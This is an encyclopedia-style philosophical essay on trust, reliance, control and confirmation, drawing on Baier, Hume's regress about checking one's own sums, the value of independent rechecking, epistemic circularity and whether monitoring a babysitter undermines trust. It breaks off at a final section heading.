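# Trust, control and confirmation: relying on what one cannot govern or check

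## What trust is, and how control differs from confirmation

Trust is a way of relying on other people. Someone who leaves the house keys with a neighbour, or tells a colleague something in confidence, depends on the other person to behave well, with no guarantee that they will. Almost all of ordinary life depends on trust. People eat food that strangers grew and packed, and they learn most of what they know about the world from others. Philosophers and social scientists ask what this attitude consists of, when it is reasonable, and how it differs from prediction or surveillance.

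A person who trusts (the trustor) usually lacks both control over what the person trusted (the trustee) does and confirmation of it. Control is the power to bring about, prevent or correct an outcome. Confirmation is finding out, on grounds other than the trustee's word, whether something is true or whether someone did something. A person can have either without the other, but the two tend to be absent together, and everyday speech does not distinguish them well. "I can't check up on her" may mean that the speaker cannot see what she does, or that the speaker could do nothing about it anyway.

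Trust is a fairly young topic in philosophy. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier searched the great moral philosophers for a general account of it. She found Locke on trust in governments, Christian writers on trust in God, and a good deal about contracts, but otherwise only hints. She granted that psychologists and sociologists had already discussed trust. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, credits her paper with prompting moral philosophers' later interest in the subject.

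### Reliance and trust

The philosopher Richard Holton defined relying on an event as making plans on the supposition that it will happen. Many later writers use this definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adopts it too. Relying on an event doesn't require believing that it will happen. Someone can set an alarm clock for six, doubt its battery, and still go to bed on the supposition that it will ring.

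If the clock fails to ring, its owner will be disappointed and may be furious, but nobody has wronged the owner. If a friend had promised to telephone at six and did not bother, the sleeper would miss the same train and would also have a complaint against the friend. Baier used this difference to distinguish trust, which can end in betrayal or at least in a let-down, from mere reliance, which can end only in disappointment. Her best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours told the time by his regular walks. If he had overslept one morning, they would have been late but would have had no grievance. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, accepts the contrast but notes that "betrayal" is a heavy word for small matters, so philosophers who use it as the mark of trust use it in a slightly technical sense.

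Kant's case also shows that one can rely on a person without trusting them, just as one relies on a clock. In Baier's example, shoppers keep buying food after someone has poisoned some of it on the shelves, because they count on poisoners to fear the new security guards. They have stopped trusting other people but still rely on their psychology, as a blackmailer does. Whether machines can be trusted at all is a further dispute. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, held that one can rely on machinery but trust only agents, "natural or artificial".

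Dormandy (2020), in her *Introduction* to a volume on trust and knowledge, explains the difference through two kinds of expectation. A woman may expect *that* her partner will wash the dishes because he generally does when she works late, even though tonight it is her turn. Or she may expect it *of* him because it is his turn, while thinking that he will probably forget. The first expectation is a forecast and the second is a demand. A person owes an apology only for failing to meet a demand.

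Trust is also normally trust to do something in particular. Simpson trusts the bus driver to drop him in the centre of town but not to give him financial advice. One person can also trust another with no task in view, and some philosophers think this kind of trust is more basic, but the debate has mostly been about trust with a task. Trusting someone with a task requires relying on both their competence and their willingness to do it, and nearly all the disagreement is about willingness.

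### What has to be added

Russell Hardin, a political scientist, based trustworthiness on self-interest. On his "encapsulated interest" account, trustees are trustworthy when they want the relationship to continue and therefore count the trustor's interests among their own. For example, a grocer gives honest weight because he wants the customer to come back next week. The account suits dealings between people who know little about each other beyond where their advantage lies. But a person can keep a relationship going without taking on all the interests that matter in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he likes having them there to daydream about sexually. As long as they do not find out, he can serve most of their interests while ignoring their interest in not being objects to him. His good conduct may be perfectly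 reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew the reason for it. Dormandy objects more fundamentally that adopting the trustor's interests for one's own advantage does not explain why failing the trustor would be a betrayal. If the trustee adopts them out of affection, the affection is what explains the betrayal.

Baier's own proposal was that to trust is to depend on another's goodwill towards oneself, rather than on their habits, fear or wish for profit. On this account, "betrayal" is the right word for broken trust because the trustee turns out to have cared less than the trustor supposed. There are counterexamples in both directions. A patient can trust a doctor's professional judgement while knowing that the doctor finds her irritating, a case that Simpson takes from Onora O'Neill. And a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the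 victim, as Holton pointed out. Jones at first tried to repair the account by also requiring that the trustor expect the trustee to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them, and by broadening "goodwill" to include conscientiousness and the like. She later abandoned goodwill altogether, for a reason that seems hard to answer. If the word means friendly feeling, the irritated doctor is a counterexample, but if it is broad enough to include the doctor, it means only that the trustee has some positive motive or other.

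Holton shifted attention from the trustee's motives to the trustor's attitude. He used P. F. Strawson's idea of the participant stance, which people take towards those they regard as responsible agents and can therefore resent or feel grateful to. For Holton, trust is reliance from within that stance, so it includes a readiness to feel betrayed. This explains why relying on an alarm clock isn't trusting it. But the account is too broad, because someone can take this stance towards a person and rely on her without trusting her. Katherine Hawley imagined a man who has come to count on his partner to cook every evening. He regards her as a responsible person, but he knows she would hate dinner to become a matter of trust between them. If she doesn't cook, he has no reason to feel betrayed.

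On Hawley's view, the man lacks a commitment from the cook. To trust someone to do something is to believe they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. She also describes a colleague who always brings too much lunch. Someone who regularly eats the leftovers relies on the colleague's poor sense of quantity. But once the two have discussed tomorrow's menu and said how much they look forward to it, the colleague owes an apology if the lunchbox is empty. The trustee's motives don't matter, since someone who keeps the commitment for any reason is trustworthy in that respect. Nor does the commitment have to be to the person who trusts. A parent can trust a daughter's friend to keep a promise, made to the daughter, to bring her home from a party.

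Andrew Kirton's objection to Hawley concerns an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The rescuers had a duty to take the officers first, but the officers were relatively safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The sailor trusted the rescuers to disregard the duty. They kept to it, he nearly drowned, and he felt betrayed, even though they had done what they had committed themselves to do. Hawley allows commitments to be implicit, so a defender could answer that the rescuers were also implicitly committed to helping whoever was in most danger. But the more readily we infer implicit commitments from feelings of betrayal, the less the account explains those feelings.

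Jones, in her later work, and Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit hold that openly relying on someone can give that person a reason to come through. The trustor makes the reliance plain and expects the trustee to find this reason compelling. The trustee may act from love or duty, but hardly from indifference, because an indifferent person would not be moved by that reason. This view is attractive because it describes how trusting people can influence them without controlling them. Its weakness is that it requires the trustee to know about the trust. Baier explicitly allowed for trust of which the trustee is unaware, and her examples include walking into dark library stacks after a glance at the few people there, who may never have noticed her. If she was right about such cases, the trust-responsive view accounts for only some trust.

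Simpson argues that it was a mistake to search for one attitude that all trust shares. He infers this partly from the fact that every definition he has found has a counterexample, and partly from the variety of ordinary usage. "I trust my wife; I will not be jealous" expresses a feeling, "I trust you to return the car" a demand, and "I know you are honourable; I trust you" a belief. He thinks we use one word for all of these because they have a common root in reliance on other people's free cooperation. Philosophers have worked on trust for only a few decades, so perhaps nobody has yet made a really good attempt at a definition, but Simpson doubts this. Perhaps a more serious problem is that a list of kinds of trust does not tell anyone when to trust. Simpson makes the same complaint about accounts that define trust as either one attitude or another, and he responds by asking what trust is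 good for instead of defining it. According to the Stanford entry, most philosophers in the field still look for a single account.

### Vulnerability and discretion

Most of these writers agree that a trustor is vulnerable and leaves the trustee some latitude. Baier first defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), she explained that "accepted" did not mean that the trustor performs an act of acceptance or thinks about betrayal beforehand. Her argument for the definition starts from the fact that people need help because they cannot look after everything they care about. Anyone close enough to take care of something, as a nurse is to a patient, is also close enough to damage it.

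The trustee needs latitude because the trustor cannot spell out in advance what taking care will involve. In Dormandy's example, a neighbour who has agreed to water the plants finds a tap running in the empty house. A good neighbour turns it off, even though nobody mentioned taps. The latitude has limits, which normal people pick up without instruction. Baier's babysitter, who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better, has failed in his trust however kindly he meant it. In *Trust*, her Tanner Lectures, Baier (1991) adds that to trust is to let the trustee decide how best to serve one's welfare in some matter and "to delay the accounting for a while". On this description, the trustor may well get confirmation later but does not insist on having it now.

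A trustor who removes the vulnerability, for instance by making threats, can still rely on the other person, but for a different reason. Simpson notes that such arrangements take more resources than they seem to, because somebody has to stand guard, which produces nothing. They also break down more easily than trust. Once the other person finds a way round the threat, they lose their reason to comply, whereas someone who has accepted another's trust has a reason that survives many changes of circumstance. He concedes that intimidation sometimes lasts a long time, as it has under authoritarian governments.

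What philosophers call therapeutic trust fits the pattern badly. Parents sometimes leave a teenager in charge of the house even though they think a party is quite likely, because they hope the experience will make the teenager more responsible in the long run. The parents are vulnerable, but if the party happens, they have less claim to feel betrayed because they half expected it.

### Between knowing and not knowing

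The German sociologist Georg Simmel, writing in the early twentieth century, placed trust between knowledge and ignorance of another person. Someone who knew everything about the other would not need trust, and someone who knew nothing would have no basis for it. Baier reached a similar idea through theology. *The Moral Weight of Trust*, an essay from the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, quotes her 1992 article, where she says that those who trust have "only limited knowledge, and usually even less control" over the people they trust. An all-knowing and otherwise all-powerful God would therefore be unable to trust, though his creatures can. Baier lists limited knowledge and limited control separately, which is easy to miss because her God has full knowledge and control.

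Niklas Luhmann, another German sociologist, described the middle position in terms of risk. Baier reports his view that trust always includes some assessment and acceptance of risk, so "risky trust" is redundant. In return, according to a sentence of Luhmann's that Simpson quotes, a society gains a capacity for action beyond exchanges that people can settle on the spot. Guido Möllering calls the step itself a "leap of faith". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his phrase for the most extreme of the views on which trust does not require a belief that the trustee will do what they are trusted to do. On that view, trust excludes the belief, because making the leap is different from being convinced.

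Hieronymi argues for nearly the opposite. Her test case, which Holton had used earlier, is a drama class exercise in which a student closes her eyes and falls backwards for the others to catch. Holton thought the student could decide to trust them even if she was quite uncertain of being caught. Hieronymi says that a hesitating student might ask herself whether she trusts the others, conclude that they will catch her, and fall. Any remaining fear is then irrational, like fear of the dark in one's own bedroom. Or the student might remain in doubt and fall anyway, for the good of the group or to avoid hurting anyone's feelings. Hieronymi reserves "full-fledged trust" for the student who believes she will be caught, and says that the doubting student entrusts herself to the others.

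She argues that nobody can believe something for reasons they don't think bear on its truth. Trusting might be useful or kind, but that has no bearing on whether these people will catch this student. So the more a person needs such considerations to go ahead, the less that person trusts. In her example, a man and a woman have agreed to meet for dinner, and the man learns of a tempting party that the woman might go to instead. He goes to the restaurant despite his doubts, and when she arrives he tells her how he decided to trust her. The woman has some cause to be hurt, because what he calls trust sounds to her like a lack of it.

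On Hawley's account, trust also involves a belief, but a much less demanding one, that the trustee has a commitment. As Simpson observes, it is usually easy to find out whether someone has made a promise, but knowing this does not settle whether they will keep it. The other part of trust, on her account, is the decision to rely on the trustee, which people may make for all sorts of reasons.

Cases in which people seem to trust, and to be right to, on thin evidence count against Hieronymi's account. In Holton's example, a shopkeeper puts a man convicted of petty theft in charge of the till, because he will never find his way back into society if everyone sensibly concludes that he can't be trusted. Hieronymi can say that the shopkeeper entrusts the till to him, and can admire her for it, so the disagreement is partly about what to call "trust". But there is also a substantive disagreement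 about how evidence affects trust. On Hieronymi's account, better grounds for thinking someone trustworthy make fuller trust possible (she suspects that these grounds are not a matter of probabilities, but they must concern the person's trustworthiness). If trust is a leap beyond the evidence, each new piece of evidence leaves less room for it, and certainty leaves none. Dormandy notes that even writers who think trust requires belief, and not just those who require some weaker positive expectation, tend to hold that one cannot trust someone to do what one is already certain they will do.

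Both sides therefore accept an epistemic gap, in that the trustor's evidence does not establish everything that must be true for the reliance to succeed. They disagree about whether the trustor bridges this gap with a belief that goes beyond the proof or with something other than belief.

### Four combinations

A trustor who dislikes the gap can try to get more control or more confirmation. Common examples show that gaining one does not necessarily bring the other.

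| Combination | Example | What the person can do about it | What the person finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and confirmation | A kettle one watches boil | Switch it on or off, add water | Sees that it boils |
| Control only | A letter one posts and never hears of again | Write it, address it, send it or keep it back | Never learns whether it arrived |
| Confirmation only | Tomorrow's weather, once it comes | Nothing | Sees whether it rains |
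| Neither | A secret that a friend abroad is keeping | Nothing, after telling it | Would probably not hear if the friend talked |

The sender of a letter fully controls its posting but depends on the postal service for its arrival. Control comes in degrees and often covers the early part of a process better than the end, which is one reason a person can have control and still not know the result. Tomorrow's weather can't be confirmed until tomorrow. Anyone who plans a picnic on the forecast bears the full risk, because confirmation will come too late to help. The secret told to a friend is the case that most resembles trust as Baier and Simmel describe it, but trust doesn't always rule out confirmation. Someone who trusts a neighbour with the plants can come home and find out exactly how they did.

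Real arrangements often combine control and confirmation. In her Tanner Lectures, Baier describes a wife who counts on her husband's fidelity because she controls the money and he knows she has reliable spies, not because she trusts him. The money gives her some control over what he does. The spies' reports give her a kind of confirmation of what he did, at least if she has reason to believe them. Because he knows about the spies, they also deter him, which is a form of control. Monitoring, in the sense of watching someone's conduct during a task, can generally serve both purposes, and the person who sets it up may not know which one they are getting.

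That uncertainty raises the question of whether a trustor who adds control to make trust safer comes to know more or merely depends on something else. The gap between the trustor's evidence and what must go right can change because the evidence grows, or because different things must go right while the evidence stays the same. In Baier's shop, the customers once depended on nobody wanting to poison them. With guards at the door, they depend on the guards being alert and the poisoners being frightened. They may well be safer, but they know no more about the particular jar in the basket than they did before, unless they have some evidence that the guards are good at their work.

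Baier gives the milder example of a man who has given his bank a standing order to send a woman the same flowers every year on her birthday. She can count on the flowers unless the bank collapses. She has learned something about how they are delivered, if he has told her, but she has no better evidence than before about whether he remembers the day.

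## Checking one's own arithmetic: what control over an act lets one know

People have more control over their own acts than over almost anything else. Someone adding up a column of figures depends on no one else, and seems both to control the act and to be able to confirm the result. If control ever brings knowledge, it should do so here, and some philosophers have argued that it does.

### Knowledge of what one makes

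In *On the Most Ancient Wisdom of the Italians* (1710), the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico held that "the true and the made are interchangeable", meaning that only the maker of a thing can fully understand it. Descartes had taken mathematical truth to be unchanging and external to humanity. As *The New Science of Giambattista Vico* explains, Vico thought that people can know mathematics because they created it, and he argued the same for history, which Descartes had disparaged. Esposito's *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition* places him in a much older line of thought that treats knowing as a form of making.

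This is partly right. The designer of a lock can say why each part is there, while a burglar has to work it out. But makers know their plan better than they know the result. A carpenter knows how long she meant a table's legs to be, but finds out whether they are equal by seeing if the table rocks. Similarly, people laid down the rules of addition, but nobody decides what a particular column adds up to, and the total is the adder's own product whether it is right or wrong.

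The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made a narrower claim in *Intention* (1957), that someone who does a thing intentionally knows what she is doing without observing herself. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* traces this category of knowledge to Wittgenstein's example of knowing how one's limbs are arranged. People can normally tell without looking that their legs are crossed, and Anscombe extended the thought to intentions. In one of her examples, a person writing on a blackboard with her eyes shut can still say what she is writing.

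Anscombe called this practical knowledge. To distinguish it from an observer's knowledge, she described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine. If his list has butter on it, the mistake is in what he did, and he would be foolish to correct the list, but if the detective wrote "butter", the mistake is in the detective's notes. An agent's knowledge of what she is doing is more like the list, because it guides the act. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, notes that many readers were sceptical of the claim and some thought it confused, but argues that it makes sense once practical knowledge is put at its centre.

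Anscombe also imagined a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing the site or receiving reports. This is about as pure a case of control without confirmation as one could construct, and she thought the man's knowledge of what was being done would be practical knowledge. But she conceded that he would need a superhuman imagination; an ordinary director would want to visit the site.

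### The carbon copier

In Donald Davidson's counterexample, a man writes heavily on a sheet of paper, intending to make ten legible copies with the carbon paper underneath. He isn't at all confident that the pressure is reaching the tenth copy. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally, since he set out to do that and is doing it by pressing hard, but he doesn't know that he is. According to Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, philosophers have almost universally rejected Anscombe's thesis because of this example. Kneer, who wants to save her account, thinks an even more powerful objection is that while the man is still writing, there is not yet a fact about whether he will succeed, so he cannot know that he will.

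One reply is that the sentence "he is making ten copies" can be true of someone who never finishes, just as "she is crossing the road" can be true of a pedestrian who turns back halfway. Michael Thompson, who defends Anscombe this way, points out that a normal copier who found the last sheet blank would try again. Such a man can know that he is making ten copies even if his first attempt is failing. If he had only one attempt, the case would be closer to buying a lottery ticket, and nobody wins a lottery intentionally. The reply also deals with Kneer's objection, because an action can be under way before anyone can say how it will end.

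But the comparison with a lottery seems too quick. A basketball player who makes half her shots scores intentionally when she does, even though she has one attempt at each and doesn't know that the ball will go in. And the copier who would try again can do so only because he can look at the sheets, so his control over the outcome depends on confirming it.

Others defend the thesis without weakening it. *What is the moral of Davidson's carbon copier?* argues that it is still worth holding that a person does something intentionally only if she knows she is doing it. Eylem Ozaltun examines Anscombe's remark "I do what happens", which ties an agent's knowledge to events in the world as well as to her intentions. Ozaltun quotes John McDowell's view that there is knowledge in intention only if what the agent says is happening really is happening.

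If McDowell is right, whether the copier has practical knowledge depends partly on the carbon paper, so he could have that knowledge without being able to tell that he has it. To find out whether the tenth copy is legible, he must lift the stack and look, which a passer-by could do just as well. The replies may save the idea that agents know what they are doing, but they don't give the copier a way to find out how the copies turned out.

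### Hume's regress

The copier depends on materials outside himself, but a person doing a sum makes every step of it, so Vico's principle should apply to her better than to anyone. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that even she cannot be certain of the result. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he granted that the rules of arithmetic are infallible but held that the people who apply them can make mistakes. He thought she should therefore treat her reasoning as a cause that usually produces truth but sometimes fails, and judge the total by how often she has been right before. Hume concluded that, in this way, "all knowledge degenerates into probability".

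Part of his evidence is that merchants rely on the structure of their accounts, rather than the certainty of numbers, to get long sums right. (He presumably meant double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction twice so that the two sides must balance.) He then imagines shortening a long column one figure at a time until only two numbers are left to add. Probability doesn't suddenly become knowledge at any length, so he thinks even the shortest sum is only probable.

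Hume then applies the same reasoning to the estimate of reliability. Millican illustrates this with his own example in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*. Suppose a person has to solve a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if her answer is wrong. Her record shows that she gets such equations right 95% of the time, so it is worth paying up to $50 for insurance. But she may have misjudged her record. According to Hume, reason obliges her to estimate how reliable she is at making such estimates, then how reliable that further estimate is, and so on without end. Every new judgement is itself only probable, and he thinks each must reduce her confidence in the answer, until none is left. If each one multiplied her confidence by 0.95, it would fall below a half after fourteen steps.

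Hume meant by "nothing" that one would have no opinion about the answer, which is different from thinking it false. He did not believe that anyone could actually reach that state. He wrote that nature has made us "to judge as well as to breathe and feel". After a step or two the reasoning becomes a strain and loses its influence on what people believe. He took this as evidence that belief owes more to feeling than to thought. On his view, the person who goes on trusting her sum is behaving normally, but her trust is not supported by reason.

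### Where the regress fails

Hume's critic Thomas Reid thought Hume had the effect of a second judgement backwards. In *Of Reasoning* (1785), Reid supposes that he has gone through a proof in Euclid several times and found no flaw. He then considers whether anything might have misled him, and finds nothing. He compares his first judgement to the testimony of a credible witness and his second to an inquiry into the witness's character. If the inquiry clears the witness, it strengthens the testimony, even though the inquiry is fallible too. If it turns up something suspicious, such as haste or a personal interest in the result, Reid would go back to the proof and examine it coolly, because a biased judgement can still be correct.

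Reid also denied that endless doubts must add up to total doubt. He compared them to the stages of Achilles' pursuit of a slower runner in the ancient puzzle, which are infinite in number but, with Reid's figures, add up to only two thousand paces. Robert Fogelin answered on Hume's behalf that the doubts needn't shrink in this way, because the chance of error may never fall below some minimum. The point about a minimum seems fair, but the reply assumes that a doubt many levels up counts in full against the original sum.

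Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, a title that repeats David Stove's verdict on Hume's argument, show why this assumption is wrong if one uses the ordinary mathematics of probability. In their example, someone adds the first thousand whole numbers by hand and gets 500,500. Let A be the claim that this total is right and B the claim that A is probably true. Earlier commentators worked out the probability of A by multiplying the probability of B by the probability of A given B. With every further level, the product gets smaller. But this leaves out the possibility that A is true although B is false. The full formula is a sum:

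P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × P(not-B)

Suppose that A has a probability of 0.9 if B is true and 0.5 if B is false, and that the same figures hold at every level. Each new doubt then replaces a probability p with 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + 0.4p. A person who is sure of B gives A a probability of 0.9. If she doubts B but is sure of the claim above it, she gives A 0.86, and one more level of doubt lowers this to 0.844. The series settles at 5/6, the value the formula leaves unchanged. Each doubt has four tenths of the effect of the one before. With other starting figures, the probability rises as levels are added.

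This result doesn't fully answer Hume. He could ask how anyone knows that 0.9 and 0.5 are the right figures, and some Hume scholars deny that he was using this notion of probability.

Millican's own objection avoids these difficulties, since he asks why a person should climb the levels at all. William Morris had defended Hume by arguing that stopping after one assessment is dogmatic, because the next assessment is just as fallible. Millican returns to the equation and says that a person who worries about her answer should check the algebra, and if she worries about the 95% she should go through her old marks again. Neither worry requires her to judge how well she generally estimates her own reliability, and she probably has no record of that to consult. He finds one unusual case where such a judgment would help. If she had often estimated her reliability and later learned that her estimates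 were always three points too high, she should lower the 95% to 92% and be willing to pay $80 for the insurance, but she would still have no reason to change her answer to the equation.

So one has reason to stop once the evidence has run out. Stopping then is not dogmatic in the way Morris feared, because anyone who finds new evidence can start again. Millican also notices that a person can learn little about her reliability from her old solutions unless a teacher, a computer or some practical outcome shows which were right. Otherwise she can only redo the mathematics with the same skills.

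### Two ways of counting again

Hume seems to have thought of repeated checking as like passing a message from person to person, which makes it less trustworthy at each step. But as Millican points out, probabilities combine differently when several pieces of evidence bear on the same claim. New witnesses to an event usually make it more likely that the event happened, even if none of them is very reliable. A second count resembles a new witness, and its value depends on how likely it is to repeat the first count's mistake.

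Suppose a bookkeeper adds 100,000 columns and gets 2% of them, or 2,000, wrong. She then adds each column again. Because she tends to misread the same handwriting and make the same carrying mistakes, she repeats a quarter of her errors exactly, so 500 wrong totals match. If she also makes a new mistake in 2% of the columns she first got right, 96,040 correct totals match. About 0.5% of the matching totals are therefore wrong.

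Now suppose that a clerk in another room does the second count without seeing her work. He has the same error rate, and his errors are independent of hers, so he also makes a mistake on 2% of her 2,000 wrong columns, which is 40. Two people who both make a mistake will usually get different totals. If their totals match in a tenth of these cases, only four wrong totals go undetected, or about 0.004% of the totals on which the two agree.

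The clerk does not even have to be good at arithmetic. Suppose he is wrong 10% of the time, five times as often as the bookkeeper, and everything else stays the same.

| Second count of 100,000 columns | Totals that agree | Wrong among them | Share wrong | Totals that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the bookkeeper herself | 96,540 | 500 | 0.5% | 3,460 |
| By an independent clerk, 2% errors | 96,044 | 4 | 0.004% | 3,956 |
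| By an independent clerk, 10% errors | 88,220 | 20 | 0.02% | 11,780 |

The careless clerk creates extra work, because somebody has to sort out almost 12,000 disagreements. But when he and the bookkeeper agree on a total, it is less than a twentieth as likely to be wrong as one she has carefully counted twice.

These error rates are invented, and real ones would vary with the handwriting and the length of the columns, but they show that the improvement doesn't come from control. The bookkeeper controls both counts in the first case and only one in the others. If she told the clerk what total to expect, or made him follow her working, she would have more control over his count but learn less from it, because he would repeat her mistakes. She could also check her work without the clerk, by using a different method. For the sum of the first thousand numbers, she could pair 1 with 1,000, 2 with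 999 and so on, which gives 500 pairs of 1,001, or 500,500. An error in the long addition is unlikely to recur in that calculation. Millican similarly suggests checking the answer to the equation by substituting it back in or by sketching the curve.

Independence is also harder to establish than it looks. The bookkeeper and the clerk may both misread a smudged 7 on the invoice as a 1, and if a supplier entered the wrong price, adding the figures again won't reveal it. The same problem arises with witnesses, and Arif Ahmed, whom Millican cites, has argued that it is very hard to know that their reports are independent in the way the mathematics requires.

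Hume had noticed the value of other people's checks. He wrote that a mathematician's confidence in a proof grows each time he goes over it, and grows still more with "the approbation of his friends". He described this as adding new probabilities. Oddly, a few paragraphs later he allowed new judgements only to lower the probability.

### Checks that rely on what they check

However good the clerk is, the bookkeeper needs her eyes to read his total, her memory to recall what the columns were for, and her reason to judge that agreement between independent counts is good evidence. She could have these abilities checked too, but she would need some of them to understand the result. Reid compared using reasoning to prove that reason is reliable to asking a man whether he is honest.

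The American philosopher William Alston gave this problem its modern name in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). He considers someone who wants to show that sense perception is reliable by compiling its record of success. One person believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and another looks to check. To count the belief as a success, the second person must trust perception. A photograph or a chain of instruments would only postpone the difficulty, since someone must eventually look at a picture or a dial. The argument is epistemically circular because anyone who accepts its premises is already relying on what the conclusion asserts, even though the conclusion is not itself a premise. Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability is epistemically circular, and he thinks that memory and reasoning are probably basic, like perception.

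Alston thought the record in such an argument can justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable and people can have justified beliefs without first proving that their sources are reliable. But he found this unsatisfying, because the same could be said for gazing into a crystal ball, which would also have an excellent record if one judged it by further gazing. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity? (2016)* argues that letting such arguments justify their conclusions has worse consequences than even Alston thought.

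The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, which makes the fault easier to see. Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's petrol gauge is reliable. Whenever she looks at it, she notes the reading, infers from the reading how much petrol is in the tank, and records that the two match. After many perfect matches, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. It may well be, but she would have the same perfect record if it were broken. She could have tested the gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank.

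Roxanne's procedure cannot turn up a mismatch, whereas even the bookkeeper's own recount exposes 1,500 of her 2,000 wrong totals. Both women rely on abilities they haven't verified from outside, so some trust remains in either case, but the recount still achieves something. Reid accepted both points. He agreed with Hume that no argument can establish the reliability of our faculties, because every argument uses them, but he thought that one cool re-examination of the evidence should count for more than Hume's infinite series of doubts.

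Philosophers often call what remains self-trust. It is closer to reliance than to the trust Baier described, because one's own faculties are not another person with discretion, and nobody can complain of betrayal by her own memory. In *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), Richard Foley argues that people can reasonably rely on their faculties even though they have no non-circular defence of them. He adds that this puts pressure on them to give some credit to other people, whose faculties are much like their own. Keith Lehrer's account in *Self-Trust* (1997) is more ambitious. He argues that a person's acceptance that she is worthy of her own trust supports the other things she accepts and is supported by them, like the keystone of an arch. This makes the circle explicit, but a critic who thinks that Roxanne has learned nothing will ask why a larger circle is better. Foley's position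 is more modest and seems easier to defend, since it doesn't claim that the person has proved her faculties reliable.

In *On Certainty*, the notes he wrote shortly before his death in 1951, Wittgenstein questioned whether checking a multiplication twenty times would make it any more certain than doing it twice or having another person go over it. In ordinary circumstances people treat a calculation as sufficiently checked, and their justifications end there. He compared the things that stay fixed while people doubt and test other things to the hinges on which a door turns. If the bookkeeper does all twenty checks herself, she also has a plainer reason to stop, because although recounting would catch most of her lapses of attention, she might misread the smudged 7 every time.

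## The babysitter on camera: whether monitoring ends trust

Checking on a person, unlike rechecking a column of figures, may offend them and change how they behave. Wanderer and Townsend, in *Is it rational to trust?* (2013), use the case of parents who go out and watch their babysitter over a remote video feed. Most people's first reaction is that the parents don't trust her and are probably watching for that reason. People react similarly to a tutor who stands over a student during a practice test in case the student cheats, or to a father who says he trusts his son to be off the computer by midnight and then installs a program that sends him a log of its use.

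The philosopher Emma Gordon, writing about such cases in 2022, points out that this reaction conflates two claims. The strong thesis is that monitoring someone's performance of a task is already not trusting them with it at that time. The moderate thesis is that monitoring damages existing trust or makes it harder for trust to develop. Suppose the parents watch the feed on Friday but not on Saturday. The strong thesis implies that they did not trust the babysitter on Friday, but it implies nothing about Saturday. The moderate thesis is a claim about cause and effect, so it would be evidence against it if Friday's watching made them readier to trust her on Saturday. Partha Dasgupta held a weaker version of the strong thesis, on which monitoring excludes trust only beyond some threshold.

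### Why watching seems to exclude trust

Baier called trust a "fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy beforehand. Other writers have tried to explain this effect. Hardin held that to trust someone is to run the risk that they will abuse their discretion. On his view, a person who watches closely enough to remove that risk is no longer trusting.

But a camera usually leaves much of the risk in place. If the parents are at a restaurant twenty minutes away and see the babysitter leave a toddler alone in the bath, they may still be too late to help. They are almost as vulnerable as they would be without the feed, yet they don't seem to trust her any more than parents who could step in at once. So a loss of vulnerability can't be the only reason their watching looks like distrust.

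Their purpose in watching seems to matter more. Keren argues in *Trust and Belief* that people who trust someone see themselves as having a reason not to take precautions against that person. He borrows the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of authority. An order gives a soldier a reason to do something and a reason not to act on certain other reasons, such as his own opinion of the plan. Raz called this second kind of reason pre-emptive. Similarly, parents who believe that a babysitter is honest and competent have a reason to leave the children with her and a pre-emptive reason not to guard against her failing them.

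Keren illustrates this with a shop owner who leaves an employee alone with a full till while she runs an errand. If she turns on the security camera first, just in case, she doesn't really trust him, even if she believes he is honest. If she is so nervous about the new employee that she forgets the camera, she doesn't trust him either, because her reason for leaving it off has nothing to do with him. If she turns it on to make a training film for future staff, he has no grounds for complaint. Whether the camera is compatible with trust depends on why she has it running.

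This also helps explain Baier's remark. Precautions such as cameras and telephone calls work by supplying evidence, so a reason not to take them is also a reason not to look for evidence or brood on it. In another of Keren's examples, a parent has heard Johnny crying but says they can trust Sarah, so they should watch the show and stop thinking about it. That would be a poor response if Johnny were screaming, and Keren allows that the strength of such reasons depends on how trustworthy the parents think Sarah is.

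It is still puzzling that trust doesn't return once an inspection has found nothing wrong. Keren answers that trustworthy people respond partly to the trust others place in them. An inspection reveals a lack of trust, and the person who inspects can foresee the effect. The parents may conclude that the babysitter would have taken special care for people who trusted her, but that they can no longer count on this. This seems right if the babysitter finds the camera, but it doesn't explain the loss of trust if she never learns about it. So either secret checks harm trust less than open ones, or they harm it in some other way.

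In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that to trust something is to rely on it while putting its reliability out of mind. People usually trust the ground in this sense and think about other things as they walk. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes examines the ground before each step, so he relies on it without trusting it. Nguyen intends his account to cover ropes and machines as well as people, and he offers it as one form of trust alongside the kinds that other philosophers describe.

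Parents who keep the feed open while they eat resemble the walker in the muddy field. But Nguyen adds that trust is a general disposition not to question, which can survive an occasional doubt. Parents who hear a siren, check the feed once and put it away may still trust the babysitter. This fits Dasgupta's threshold better than Gordon's wording of the strong thesis, which implies that they stopped trusting her while they looked.

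### Watching that does no harm

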